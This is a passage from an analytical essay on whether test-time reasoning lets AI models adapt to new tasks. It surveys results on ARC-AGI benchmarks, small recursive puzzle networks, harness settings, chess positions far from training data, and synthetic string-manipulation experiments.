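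The thesis also describes a failed attempt to improve models without more pre-training. Snell and his co-workers fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's, but the models got no better at factual questions, and sometimes got worse. Larger base models did improve. This tested imitation rather than reasoning, but it suggests that knowledge is hard to replace. A model can't work out someone's date of birth by thinking for longer if nothing in its training or its prompt bears on it.

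In the other direction, training can replace some test-time reasoning. Snell demonstrates this with a method called context distillation, applied to sums of up to eight digits:

1. A small language model, T5-small, learns to write out its working from 500 examples. It then gets 93% of eight-digit sums right.
2. The model solves a large number of random sums in this way.
3. A copy of the model trains on the same sums and the final answers, with the working removed.

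Before the third step, the copy got no eight-digit sums right when it answered without writing out its working. Afterwards it got 95% right under the same condition. The network had enough layers to do the sums in a single pass, but it needed its own written reasoning to produce the training data. Not every chain of thought can be compressed into a single pass, since following a very long list of cup swaps probably takes more sequential steps than a network with a fixed number of layers has.

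Context distillation also requires someone to know in advance what kind of question to practise. A related method, sleep-time compute, lets a model study the background to a question before receiving the question. It helped more when the question was easier to predict from the background. This supports Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence. Preparation can replace reasoning when developers can anticipate the task, and he designed ARC-AGI to prevent them from anticipating its tasks.

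### Fitting a network to a single puzzle

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Isaac Liao and Albert Gu ask whether lossless compression can by itself produce intelligent behaviour. They built CompressARC to adapt to a puzzle without first training on other puzzles or on text.

Compression helps with ARC because a short description of a puzzle has to use its rule. Suppose a puzzle has three examples with 10-by-10 grids, and each output mirrors its input. With ten possible colours, listing an output cell by cell takes about 332 bits, so three outputs take about 1,000 bits. A description that states the instruction "mirror the input" once can leave out all three outputs. Applying the same instruction to the test input gives the missing answer.

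CompressARC looks for such a description by gradient descent:

1. It starts with a network of 76,000 parameters, set at random, for one puzzle.
2. The network generates all of the puzzle's grids, including the missing one, from a compact internal code.
3. The loss estimates the length of the whole description. It adds the information in the code to the information needed to correct the network's mistakes on the known grids, with a further penalty that keeps the network simple.
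4. Training reduces this loss by adjusting both the code and the weights. The missing grid isn't part of the loss, so the network fills it in using whatever it has found in the others.
5. After about 20 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, CompressARC gives its answer. The next puzzle starts from a new random network.

Chollet and colleagues report that a network with no pre-training solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. GPT-4.5 scored about 10% on ARC-AGI-1, though on a different set of tasks. So a network can adapt to some new rules that very large language models failed to apply, even without pre-training. This is good evidence that the ability to adapt doesn't have to come from training on human text.

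CompressARC still has some prior knowledge, which its designers built into the network. The network is equivariant, so certain changes to a puzzle, such as swapping two colours, change the answer in the corresponding way without any training. Chollet's definition counts this as prior knowledge in the denominator. But it is very little compared with trillions of tokens of text, and none of it concerns a particular puzzle.

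### A small network that revises its answer

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, describes the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a network with 7 million parameters and only two layers. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, both on the public evaluation sets. TRM keeps three lists of numbers: the question $x$, its current answer $y$, and a working state $z$. It answers in rounds:

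1. It updates $z$ six times, each time using $x$, $y$ and the previous $z$.
2. It updates $y$ once, using $z$ and the previous $y$.
3. It does steps 1 and 2 three times in total, which completes a round.
4. It carries $y$ and $z$ into the next round, for 16 rounds.

Training uses deep supervision, which compares $y$ with the correct answer after every round and adjusts the weights, so the network learns to improve an answer that is still wrong. Each round runs two layers 21 times, for 42 layers of computation, and 16 rounds bring the total to 672. TRM passes on its intermediate results as numbers that need not mean anything to a reader, unlike the text in a chain of thought.

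On Sudoku, this repetition helped more than a larger network did. A version of TRM without attention, trained on 1,000 difficult puzzles, solved 87.4% of the test puzzles. With fewer updates per round, it solved 73.7%. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the number of layers and reduced the repetition to keep the total computation similar, it solved 79.5%. She attributes this lower score to overfitting.

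TRM simplifies the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters in two networks, one updated more often than the other. On ARC, most of HRM's benefit may come from deep supervision, in which the model corrects its answer over several rounds, rather than from the two-network recursion. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that in ARC Prize's 2025 analysis of HRM, deep supervision raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, while replacing an ordinary model with the two-network recursion raised it only from 35.7% to 39.0%.

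### How much practice the small networks get

TRM also trains on much more ARC data than CompressARC does. For ARC-AGI-1, it trains on 800 puzzles and another 160 from a similar collection called ConceptARC, with 1,000 altered copies of each. The copies change the colours or rotate, reflect or move the grids. The training data includes the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles, but not the answers TRM has to predict. At test time, TRM answers altered copies of a puzzle and chooses the most common answer.

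Chollet and colleagues group HRM and TRM with methods that fit a new network to each task using only that task's examples. CompressARC fits this description, but Jolicoeur-Martineau describes TRM as one network trained on all the tasks together, so skills learned on one puzzle can help with another. TRM's score is evidence that a network can learn ARC without human text, but weaker evidence that it can work out a new rule from three examples.

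*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by an independent developer, measures how much the shared training matters. The developer trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, and it matched TRM's score on ARC-AGI-1 without recursion. When trained on each task separately, as in CompressARC, it scored only 20%. The result is unreviewed, but it agrees closely with CompressARC's. Both suggest that about a fifth of these puzzles can be solved from their own examples, and that practice on other ARC tasks accounts for the rest of TRM's score.

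The same developer objects to calling TRM a 7-million-parameter model, because it also learns an embedding, or list of numbers, for every puzzle and every altered copy. With 960 tasks, 1,000 copies of each and 512 numbers per embedding, that could add about 490 million parameters. The network uses the embeddings to identify which puzzle it is working on. Removing the task embeddings from the developer's own transformer lowered its score to 24%. A puzzle absent from training would have no embedding, so TRM would need further training before it could attempt it.

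These are the scores side by side. All are for public evaluation tasks, except that NVARC's is for private ones.

| System | What it learns from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | One puzzle at a time | 20% | 4% |
| Ordinary transformer | One puzzle at a time | 20% | not reported |
| Ordinary transformer | Many ARC tasks together | 44% | 7% |
| HRM | Many ARC tasks together | 40.3% | 5.0% |
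| TRM | Many ARC tasks together | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| NVARC | Pre-training, synthetic puzzles and the test puzzles | not reported | 24.03% |

### Test-time training after pre-training

NVARC, which won the 2025 ARC Prize competition, used both pre-training and adaptation. Its main method was test-time training on each task's own examples. Three examples per task are very few, so researchers create more from them. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues, who applied the method to ARC in 2024, held back one example at a time and trained a language model to predict it from the others. They also trained the model on rotated and recoloured versions. The model then answered the real test question with its temporarily adjusted weights.

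During 2024, this and other methods raised the best score on ARC-AGI-1's private tasks from 33% to 55.5%. Chollet and colleagues credit test-time training with the top competition score in both 2024 and 2025. NVARC scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, three times TRM's score, at a cost of about $0.20 per task.

*Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) contrasts the small networks with the 2024 competition entries, which had 1 to 7 billion parameters and were trained before adapting to the competition tasks. NVARC's lead over TRM suggests that training in advance and adapting at test time works better than adapting alone. However, NVARC also relied heavily on synthetic puzzles, so the comparison doesn't show how much its pre-training on text contributed. A fair test would give a pre-trained network and a randomly initialised one the same synthetic puzzles and test-time training.

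### Adapting weights and adapting in writing

CompressARC's success doesn't show that a chain of thought can work without pre-training. CompressARC learns a puzzle's rule by changing its weights, using a loss that measures precisely how far it is from reproducing the examples. A reasoning model has to propose a rule in words or symbols, detect when the rule fails, and generate another, all with abilities it acquired in training. Chollet counts both methods as test-time adaptation, but they could depend on pre-training to very different degrees.

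The small transformers that tracked rearrangements of five objects are a closer test of written reasoning without human text, because they learned only from artificial data. But the researchers chose the procedure and showed the transformers every step of it. None of these studies trained a network without human text to find an unfamiliar rule by writing out its reasoning.

The puzzle networks are also much narrower than a reasoning model. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a separate TRM for each kind of puzzle, and the version that did best on Sudoku solved none of the mazes. TRM can give only one answer to a question and needs many examples with known answers. A reasoning model can attempt a Sudoku, a proof and a programming problem with the same weights, although DeepSeek R1 and two other language models solved none of the Sudokus in her comparison.

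No one has shown that adaptation without pre-training improves steadily with scale. Adding layers to TRM lowered its accuracy on Sudoku, and so did increasing the computation per round from 42 layers to 72. The ordinary transformer did improve when its layers were doubled from four to eight, along with other changes, and its developer expects that the approach could reach 65% on ARC-AGI-1. Even that would be a result on only one family of puzzles. Pre-training has a scaling law that covers many orders of magnitude, and reasoning models have at least a few published curves, but the small networks have only a handful of scores.

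## How reasoning models fare on tasks built to be new

While the small puzzle networks stayed below 8% on ARC-AGI-2, commercial reasoning models came close to solving the whole benchmark. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. By December, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5% in July 2026, and OpenAI reported 95.0% for its next model in September, in the announcement *GPT-6 Astra*.

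An ARC-AGI-2 task may require applying several rules in sequence, or use a shape as a symbol for something else. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the next benchmark in the series.

### Adaptation or preparation

ARC Prize thinks scores rose almost 90 points in 14 months both because models became much better at working out unfamiliar rules and because the rules became more familiar to them. Its evidence of familiarity is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code, which the prompt never mentioned. But the model could have learned this code from web pages about the benchmark without getting any practice at solving tasks. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether developers exposed their models to ARC by accident or on purpose.

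The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could give a model far more practice than that. The model writes new puzzles in the style of the public ones and attempts them, and a program checks the solutions. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeats the process. With millions of such puzzles, almost any private task would resemble one the model had practised. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but the colour code is the only direct evidence it gives.

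If dense practice explains the scores, a model should solve many ARC tasks without reasoning at length. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a blog post from September 2026, reports a test in which Astra was given versions of ARC tasks with one-token answers and told to answer immediately. Astra wrote no hidden reasoning and got 92% of the ARC-AGI-1 items and 55% of the ARC-AGI-2 items right. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 had scored 28% and 1%. These figures aren't comparable with the official ones, since the official test requires an entire grid as the answer. The blog post's test also used public benchmarks, so Astra may have seen the puzzles before.

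Astra evidently does in a single pass much of what GPT-5.5 could not, as one would expect from dense practice. But its single-pass accuracy also rose on tasks that don't resemble ARC puzzles, from 44% to 100% on a test of causal reasoning, from 63% to 100% on chained look-ups, and from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics. On Sudoku, which developers can generate and check in unlimited numbers, it rose only from 25% to 31%. Practice on ARC-like puzzles alone is unlikely to produce this pattern, but a better pre-trained network might, and so might reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks.

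### Games without instructions

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to be harder to prepare for. It consists of 135 small games, which the player explores one turn at a time on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and in later levels the player has to combine what they have learned. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

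Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately rely on different mechanics, so practising on the public games should help less than it did with the earlier benchmarks. ARC Prize also checked that the games differed from one another, and judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. It ran a million steps of random play on later levels to make sure that nobody could win them by luck.

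The score depends on how many actions the player uses. Ten members of the public tried each game without preparation, and the baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who finished it. If the baseline is $h$ actions and a model takes $a$, with $a$ at least as large as $h$, the level scores

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level scores 25% for that level. ARC Prize stops a model that reaches five times the baseline, so any level it finishes earns at least 4%. Using fewer actions than the baseline earns a small bonus, and later levels count for more.

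This score does not penalise long reasoning. It measures how much experience of a game the player needs, which is part of the denominator in Chollet's ratio for intelligence. It leaves out the rest of the denominator, which is the knowledge and practice the player brings to the game.

When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one, not that most people would. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

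At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The first level of a five-level game is worth one fifteenth of the game's total, so a model that finished only the first level of every such game at the human pace would have scored 6.7%. The best models were therefore failing levels meant as tutorials, or wasting moves on them.

### What the models got wrong

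After the launch, ARC Prize examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the private games. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, it used AI tools to compare the models' reasoning on the public games with a written strategy for each game, and a person then checked the findings.

The most common error was identifying what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn and dip a bucket to copy a picture. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the bucket by its fourth move and had observed another key pour paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two actions.

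The models also mistook new games for famous ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and wasted its moves testing that idea.

Winning one level could leave a model worse off on the next. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions, based on the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

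The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the Breakout mistake as interpolation between learned patterns instead of the formation of an abstract rule. That seems right, since a superficial resemblance to a well-known game determined what GPT-5.5 tried. The failure with the bucket was different. Opus 4.7 had learned what both keys did from its own experiments, so it had the knowledge it needed but didn't combine it. Chollet would call this a failure to recombine, and it occurred in a model with reasoning training.

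### The harness and what it remembers

Some of these failures may have come from the way ARC Prize ran the test. A harness is the program that shows the model each new frame of the game and passes the model's move back. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model. It keeps the model's visible replies, including any notes the model writes in them, but discards the hidden reasoning before each reply.

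OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again before every move, using a record of past moves and its own brief notes. The harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could look back at no more than about 42 frames.

OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and instead of dropping old messages it used compaction, which summarises the conversation when it grows too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. Its weights were the same in both runs, so more pre-training or reinforcement learning can't explain the difference. The result also shows that the amount of reasoning is a poor measure of its value, because GPT-5.6 Sol did better with less reasoning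 when it could build on its earlier conclusions. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so the Standard harness had removed information they were trained to use.

Losing the reasons for its earlier moves may explain why GPT-5.5 kept switching theories in the earlier runs. In one game it correctly identified a mirror effect, then moved on to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. This is a less convincing explanation for Opus 4.7, whose mistaken theory about teleporting persisted from one level to the next. Good play was also still possible with the harness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on the semi-private games in July without OpenAI's settings, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

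ARC Prize now also reports results from a second harness, Provider Adapter, which uses the features a company designed to manage its own model's context. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. These two settings contain no advice about the games, so they are not the heavy prompt optimisation that Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings about in connection with Astra's record scores. Chollet told The Decoder that he accepts general-purpose settings if every customer can use them and the company did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that comparisons between companies become less even when each uses its own settings.

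Researchers at Duke University developed a harness with game-specific strategies, using a few public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but left it at 0% on another. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper cites this contrast as a reason to keep such harnesses off the official leaderboard, because their designers supply part of the intelligence being measured.

### How Astra played

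In September 2026, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with Provider Adapter. A model would score about 62.7% if it finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline, or if it played at the human pace but failed some of the harder levels, so the lower score doesn't mean that Astra solved 62.7% of the games.

Astra turned its observations into rules and used them to plan, which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had mostly failed to do. It invented a shorthand for each game. One set of notes listed which cell to click to lengthen or rotate each part of a mechanism, and the order of the changes. Another tracked the number of turns and the player's position, direction and load.

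With Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model has inferred how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even in games they could solve. The baseline leaves out testers who never finished a level, so Astra was compared with the more successful ones.

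The games Astra played are still easier than most real situations, because each one follows fixed rules, has a definite goal and waits for the player to move. ARC Prize gives this limited scope as one reason for not calling Astra a general intelligence.

### What "none" still permits

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Costs are for the whole set of 55 semi-private games, to the nearest $100.

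| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

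Astra could still reason at test time in the bottom row, because the setting governs the hidden reasoning that comes before a reply, not what the model writes in the reply. In the prompt it published with the benchmark, ARC Prize tells the model that the game will execute the last action in its reply, and that "your entire reply will be carried to the next turn". Astra can therefore write down what it has noticed, propose a rule and make a plan before naming an action, then read all of this back on the next move, which is effectively a chain of thought. So the row doesn't show that Astra can master unfamiliar games without test-time reasoning.

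A model playing a game can also learn by pressing a key and seeing what happens, whereas a model solving an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has to test a candidate rule in its own reasoning. Each move in the game brings new information and another series of passes through the network.

The costs confirm that "none" isn't a low-compute setting. With the Standard harness, the run at "none" cost $49,800, nearly twice as much as the run at maximum effort. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens and less for input, so this pays for at least about a billion tokens, or 18 million per game. Astra probably used many of these to reread old frames, so the cost doesn't show how much it wrote.

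The Standard harness may also explain why Astra did better at "none" than at "low". At "low", Astra could think in hidden reasoning, which the harness then discarded. At "none", it had to put any written thinking in the reply, where it could use it again. ARC Prize hasn't tested this explanation, but the Provider Adapter results are consistent with it, because that harness keeps the hidden reasoning and "low" scores slightly higher than "none". From "low" to "max", more hidden reasoning clearly helped under the Standard harness. With Provider Adapter, all the scores are too close to 100% to measure the benefit of more reasoning.

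To test how well Astra plays without written reasoning, ARC Prize would have to limit each reply to a single action and stop the model from keeping notes. The one-token ARC puzzles come closer to this, though they are not games. The same blog post roughly estimates that Astra, answering immediately, can solve half of the problems that take a person 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Because Astra did so well on the existing tests, the researchers based the estimate partly on ten imaginary harder ones, on which they assumed it would score zero.

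Part of this improvement could come from a change in the network's design rather than from the amount of pre-training or reinforcement learning. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once before producing a token. This would give it more sequential steps in each pass and reduce its need to write out intermediate results. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka cautions that the report may have misunderstood the technique and that making a model larger could have the same effect.

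### Problems that nobody had solved

Outsiders can't check whether a game was new to Astra, because they don't know which games OpenAI used in training. Unsolved mathematical problems avoid part of this difficulty, because the training data can't have contained a solution unless someone had published one that other mathematicians overlooked. The data may well have contained the methods needed to find a solution, though.

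Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set contains 68 problems that nobody had solved. In a fixed-budget run, a pre-release version of Astra solved 2 of them. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult problems with known answers, Astra scored 97.6%.

This gap should not be attributed entirely to memorisation. The people who wrote the Tier 4 problems knew the answers, whereas mathematicians had not managed to solve the Erdős problems, which should make them much harder even for someone who has memorised nothing. Still, the two solutions are better evidence of going beyond known answers than any number of solved Tier 4 problems, and the 66 failures show how rarely Astra could do it within that budget.

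OpenAI also credits Astra with two advances on the gaps between prime numbers. For over a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. The other advance improves part of a bound on unusually large gaps, which had stood for more than 80 years. Both strengthen existing results, so earlier proofs probably supplied many of the ideas. OpenAI chose which successes to announce, so they are weak evidence of how often Astra succeeds, whereas the Erdős run at least gives a rate.

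### Three readings of the same record

Chollet thinks the record shows how much test-time adaptation added. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that language models without it still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The mathematical results also fit the claim that reasoning works best where the model has broad knowledge and a way to check its answers. But the paper goes further, arguing that models remain bound to task-specific training, now on chains of reasoning rather than on answers. Unless Astra was trained on a much wider collection of games, its results are hard to reconcile with this stronger claim, because the private games differ so much from the public ones.

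Someone who shares Amodei's view would emphasise that scores rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months while developers kept using next-token prediction and reinforcement learning. OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and the model improved both in single-pass answers and in long games. One would expect this whether the two kinds of scaling were one process or OpenAI had scaled two different processes at the same time.

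GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled without any change to its weights, so the Standard harness had failed to measure much of the model's existing ability. Supporters of the elicitation view can cite this result, but the weights came from reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. The comparison shows that a test can underestimate a reasoning model, but it doesn't show that the base model could have played the games.

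The scores don't show which of these readings is right, because between GPT-5.5 and Astra OpenAI may have changed the size of the network, the pre-training text, the amount of reinforcement learning, the tasks used for it and the way the layers run. Its announcement doesn't include how much compute went into each stage or how much each stage contributed.

Even a full list of the games in Astra's training data wouldn't settle the matter, because a developer can provide practice at either stage, by including written solutions to similar games in the pre-training text or by letting the model play them during reinforcement learning. To separate the effects, OpenAI would have to give the same base model different amounts of reinforcement learning, give different base models the same amount, and test them all with the same harness on games that resemble nothing in the training data. Zhang, Neubig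 and Yue could vary the stages separately in their study of word problems because they trained the models from scratch.

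## How far reasoning carries from the training data in controlled tests

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how far the ARC-AGI-3 games were from Astra's training data. Some researchers avoid this problem by choosing tasks whose distance from the training data they can set or estimate, then measuring how accuracy falls as that distance grows. If reasoning gives a model a new way to adapt, accuracy should fall less steeply with reasoning than without it. If reasoning just makes the model better at everything, accuracy should rise by the same amount at every distance.

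### Rare answers and rare tasks

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview on some of the tasks on which GPT-4 had favoured probable text. On the simple cipher, accuracy fell as the answers became less probable, from 51% to 13% for GPT-4 and from 92% to 47% for o1-preview.

Whether reasoning made the fall in accuracy less steep depends on how the fall is measured. Between probable and improbable answers, GPT-4 lost 38 percentage points and o1-preview lost 45. But GPT-4 kept only a quarter of its accuracy, while o1-preview kept half. O1-preview's error rate rose more than sixfold (from 8% to 53%), while GPT-4's less than doubled (from 49% to 87%). Whichever measure is used, o1-preview was more accurate than GPT-4 on both probable and improbable answers, and its accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was.

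o1-preview improved more clearly on rare versions of common tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letter of each word 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for the usual first letter. Since scores this close to 100% can hide a difference, McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted the list into alphabetical order much more reliably than into reverse order. It decoded a shift of 12 letters about as well as the far more common shift of 13 when the answer was probable, but less well when it was not. For ciphers and acronyms, it also used many more tokens on the rare version, so part of its even performance came from spending more computation on unfamiliar tasks.

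### Chess positions that no game would reach

GPT-4 and o1-preview differ in more than their reasoning. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, made a closer comparison by running GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort. They used three sets of 500 positions:

- Familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
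- Near positions came from ten random legal moves by each side, and were absent from the database.
- Far positions had both kings and up to ten more pieces per side placed on random squares.

The model received each position as text and had to name one move. The chess program Stockfish then measured, in hundredths of a pawn, how much the move worsened the player's position. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000. The table gives the average loss, with the share of illegal moves in brackets.

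| Model | Familiar | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 648 (62.8%) | 893 (82.4%) | 989 (95.8%) |
| GPT-4o | 175 (14.4%) | 514 (28.0%) | 849 (67.6%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 (3.0%) | 441 (21.0%) | 838 (65.0%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 (0%) | 70 (0%) | 287 (12.4%) |

Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 without much reasoning reduced the average loss by 91% on familiar positions but by only 15% on far ones. Letting GPT-5 reason then cut the loss on far positions by two thirds. This supports Chollet's view that test-time adaptation does something that two generations of larger and better-trained models had not done. However, OpenAI also changed the later stages of training between generations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training.

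Pleiss and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that chains of thought mainly act as "amplifiers of memorization". In their main analysis, where they read the moves in a different notation, GPT-5's loss on far positions was about 16 times its loss on familiar ones with minimal reasoning, and about 25 times with moderate reasoning. But the ratio grew because the loss on familiar positions fell close to zero. The difference between the two losses shrank from 783 to 278, according to the figures in the table.

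They also argue that reasoning is less efficient on unfamiliar positions. GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on a familiar position and 17,000 on a far one, and its loss fell by 22.5% per 1,000 tokens on familiar positions but 3.8% on far ones. The difference in token use made this result almost inevitable. A loss can't fall by more than 100%, so even perfect play on the far positions would have given only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens.

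Illegal moves are better evidence of a failure to generalise, since the rules are the same in every position. However, the player to move was in check in 54% of far positions and 0.4% of familiar ones, and check makes most ordinary moves illegal. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of far positions where it was in check and 0.9% of those where it was not. Its remaining illegal moves therefore had more to do with check than with the unusual arrangement of the pieces. Even when they were not in check, the models without reasoning made illegal moves more often in far positions than in near ones.

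Positions far from the training data may also be harder for any player. The average loss of Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that learned chess by playing itself, was 14 times as high on its worst set (53.7) as on its best (3.9). Pleiss and colleagues had no human players to compare with, so nobody knows how much of GPT-5's decline would also appear in human play.

Two newer models show the same pattern at their lowest reasoning settings. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played illegal moves in 0.2% of familiar positions and 51.6% of far ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 2.2% and 72.0%. Part of Claude's 72.0% is due to the test's limit of 1,024 tokens, which it reached on 40% of far positions because it started writing out its reasoning despite instructions not to. Without those responses, its rate was 54.3%.

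### Networks trained on a known set of problems

The chess study relies on an estimate of what was in GPT-5's training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues removed this uncertainty in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) by training networks of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch on artificial problems about strings of letters. The problems use two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. Each problem requires two operations in a row, and the network writes the intermediate string before the answer.

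| Combinations in training | Combination tested | Written steps right | Answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace twice; replace and move, in either order | Move twice | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace, then move | Move, then replace | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, the networks moved a letter correctly but got the second operation wrong. In training, whenever the first operation moved a letter, the second was a replacement. A network that repeats this pattern turns BCDA into OPQN, but the right answer is CDAB. In the second row, the networks carried out the operations in the order used in training. They still got every answer right because the order of these two operations makes no difference. With another pair whose order does matter, both the steps and the answers were always wrong.

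Length was just as much of an obstacle. Networks trained only on four-letter strings solved all the new four-letter problems but none with two, three, five or six letters. They added or removed letters to bring their working back to the training length. Zhao and colleagues also varied the format by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens in the question, and accuracy fell as the noise increased. This result is harder to interpret, because deleting a letter from the string removes information that even a perfect solver would need.

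Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem. Let $R$ be the expected loss, $B$ the largest possible loss and $\Delta$ the distance between the training and test distributions, which runs from 0 to 1. Then

$$R_{\text{test}} \le R_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta.$$

This inequality limits how badly a network can do, but it doesn't imply that a network must do badly when $\Delta$ is large. If no test problem could have occurred in training, $\Delta$ is 1 and the limit is at least $2B$, twice the worst possible loss, so any network satisfies the inequality, whether it has learned the rule perfectly or fails every time.

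### How far small models speak for large ones

Size alone doesn't seem to explain these failures. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in their 3-billion-parameter networks, and similar trends in Meta's Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 14B after fine-tuning them on the same kind of problem. Larger networks learned the training problems faster but failed in the same way on problems that differed from them.

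The training data had very little variety, however. Training on three combinations of operations gives a network little evidence that operations combine freely, and training only on four-letter strings gives it none that length can change. In the number-prediction experiments described earlier, transformers began to solve new tasks only after training on enough different ones. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that accuracy on other lengths improved when they grouped the training texts to include a range of lengths. When they fine-tuned a network on data that included the missing combination, it learned the combination quickly even though the combination made up only about 0.015% of the data.

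Commercial models are trained on far more kinds of instruction, and o1-preview's results on ciphers show the difference this can make. Zhao and colleagues' replacement operation is the same as the common 13-letter shift, but o1-preview could also handle a 12-letter shift with little or no loss of accuracy when the answer was probable text. Both shifts presumably appeared in its training data, though the 12-letter shift is rare enough that GPT-4 had struggled with it. The small networks' results are therefore good evidence that writing out steps doesn't by itself produce a general procedure, but weak evidence of what a model can do after broad pre-training and reinforcement learning, since the small networks had neither.

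Their main experiments also can't show whether reasoning changes the slope, because all the networks write out their steps. Testing this would require a second set of networks trained to answer the same problems directly.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple compared models with and without reasoning on puzzles they could lengthen step by step. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles, each with a size $N$:

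| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $N$ disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^N-1$ moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $N$ red and $N$ blue checkers on a line with one empty space | $(N+1)^2-1$ moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry $N$ actors and their $N$ agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 moves for $N=3$ |
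| Blocks World | Rearrange $N$ blocks into a given stack, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to $N$ |

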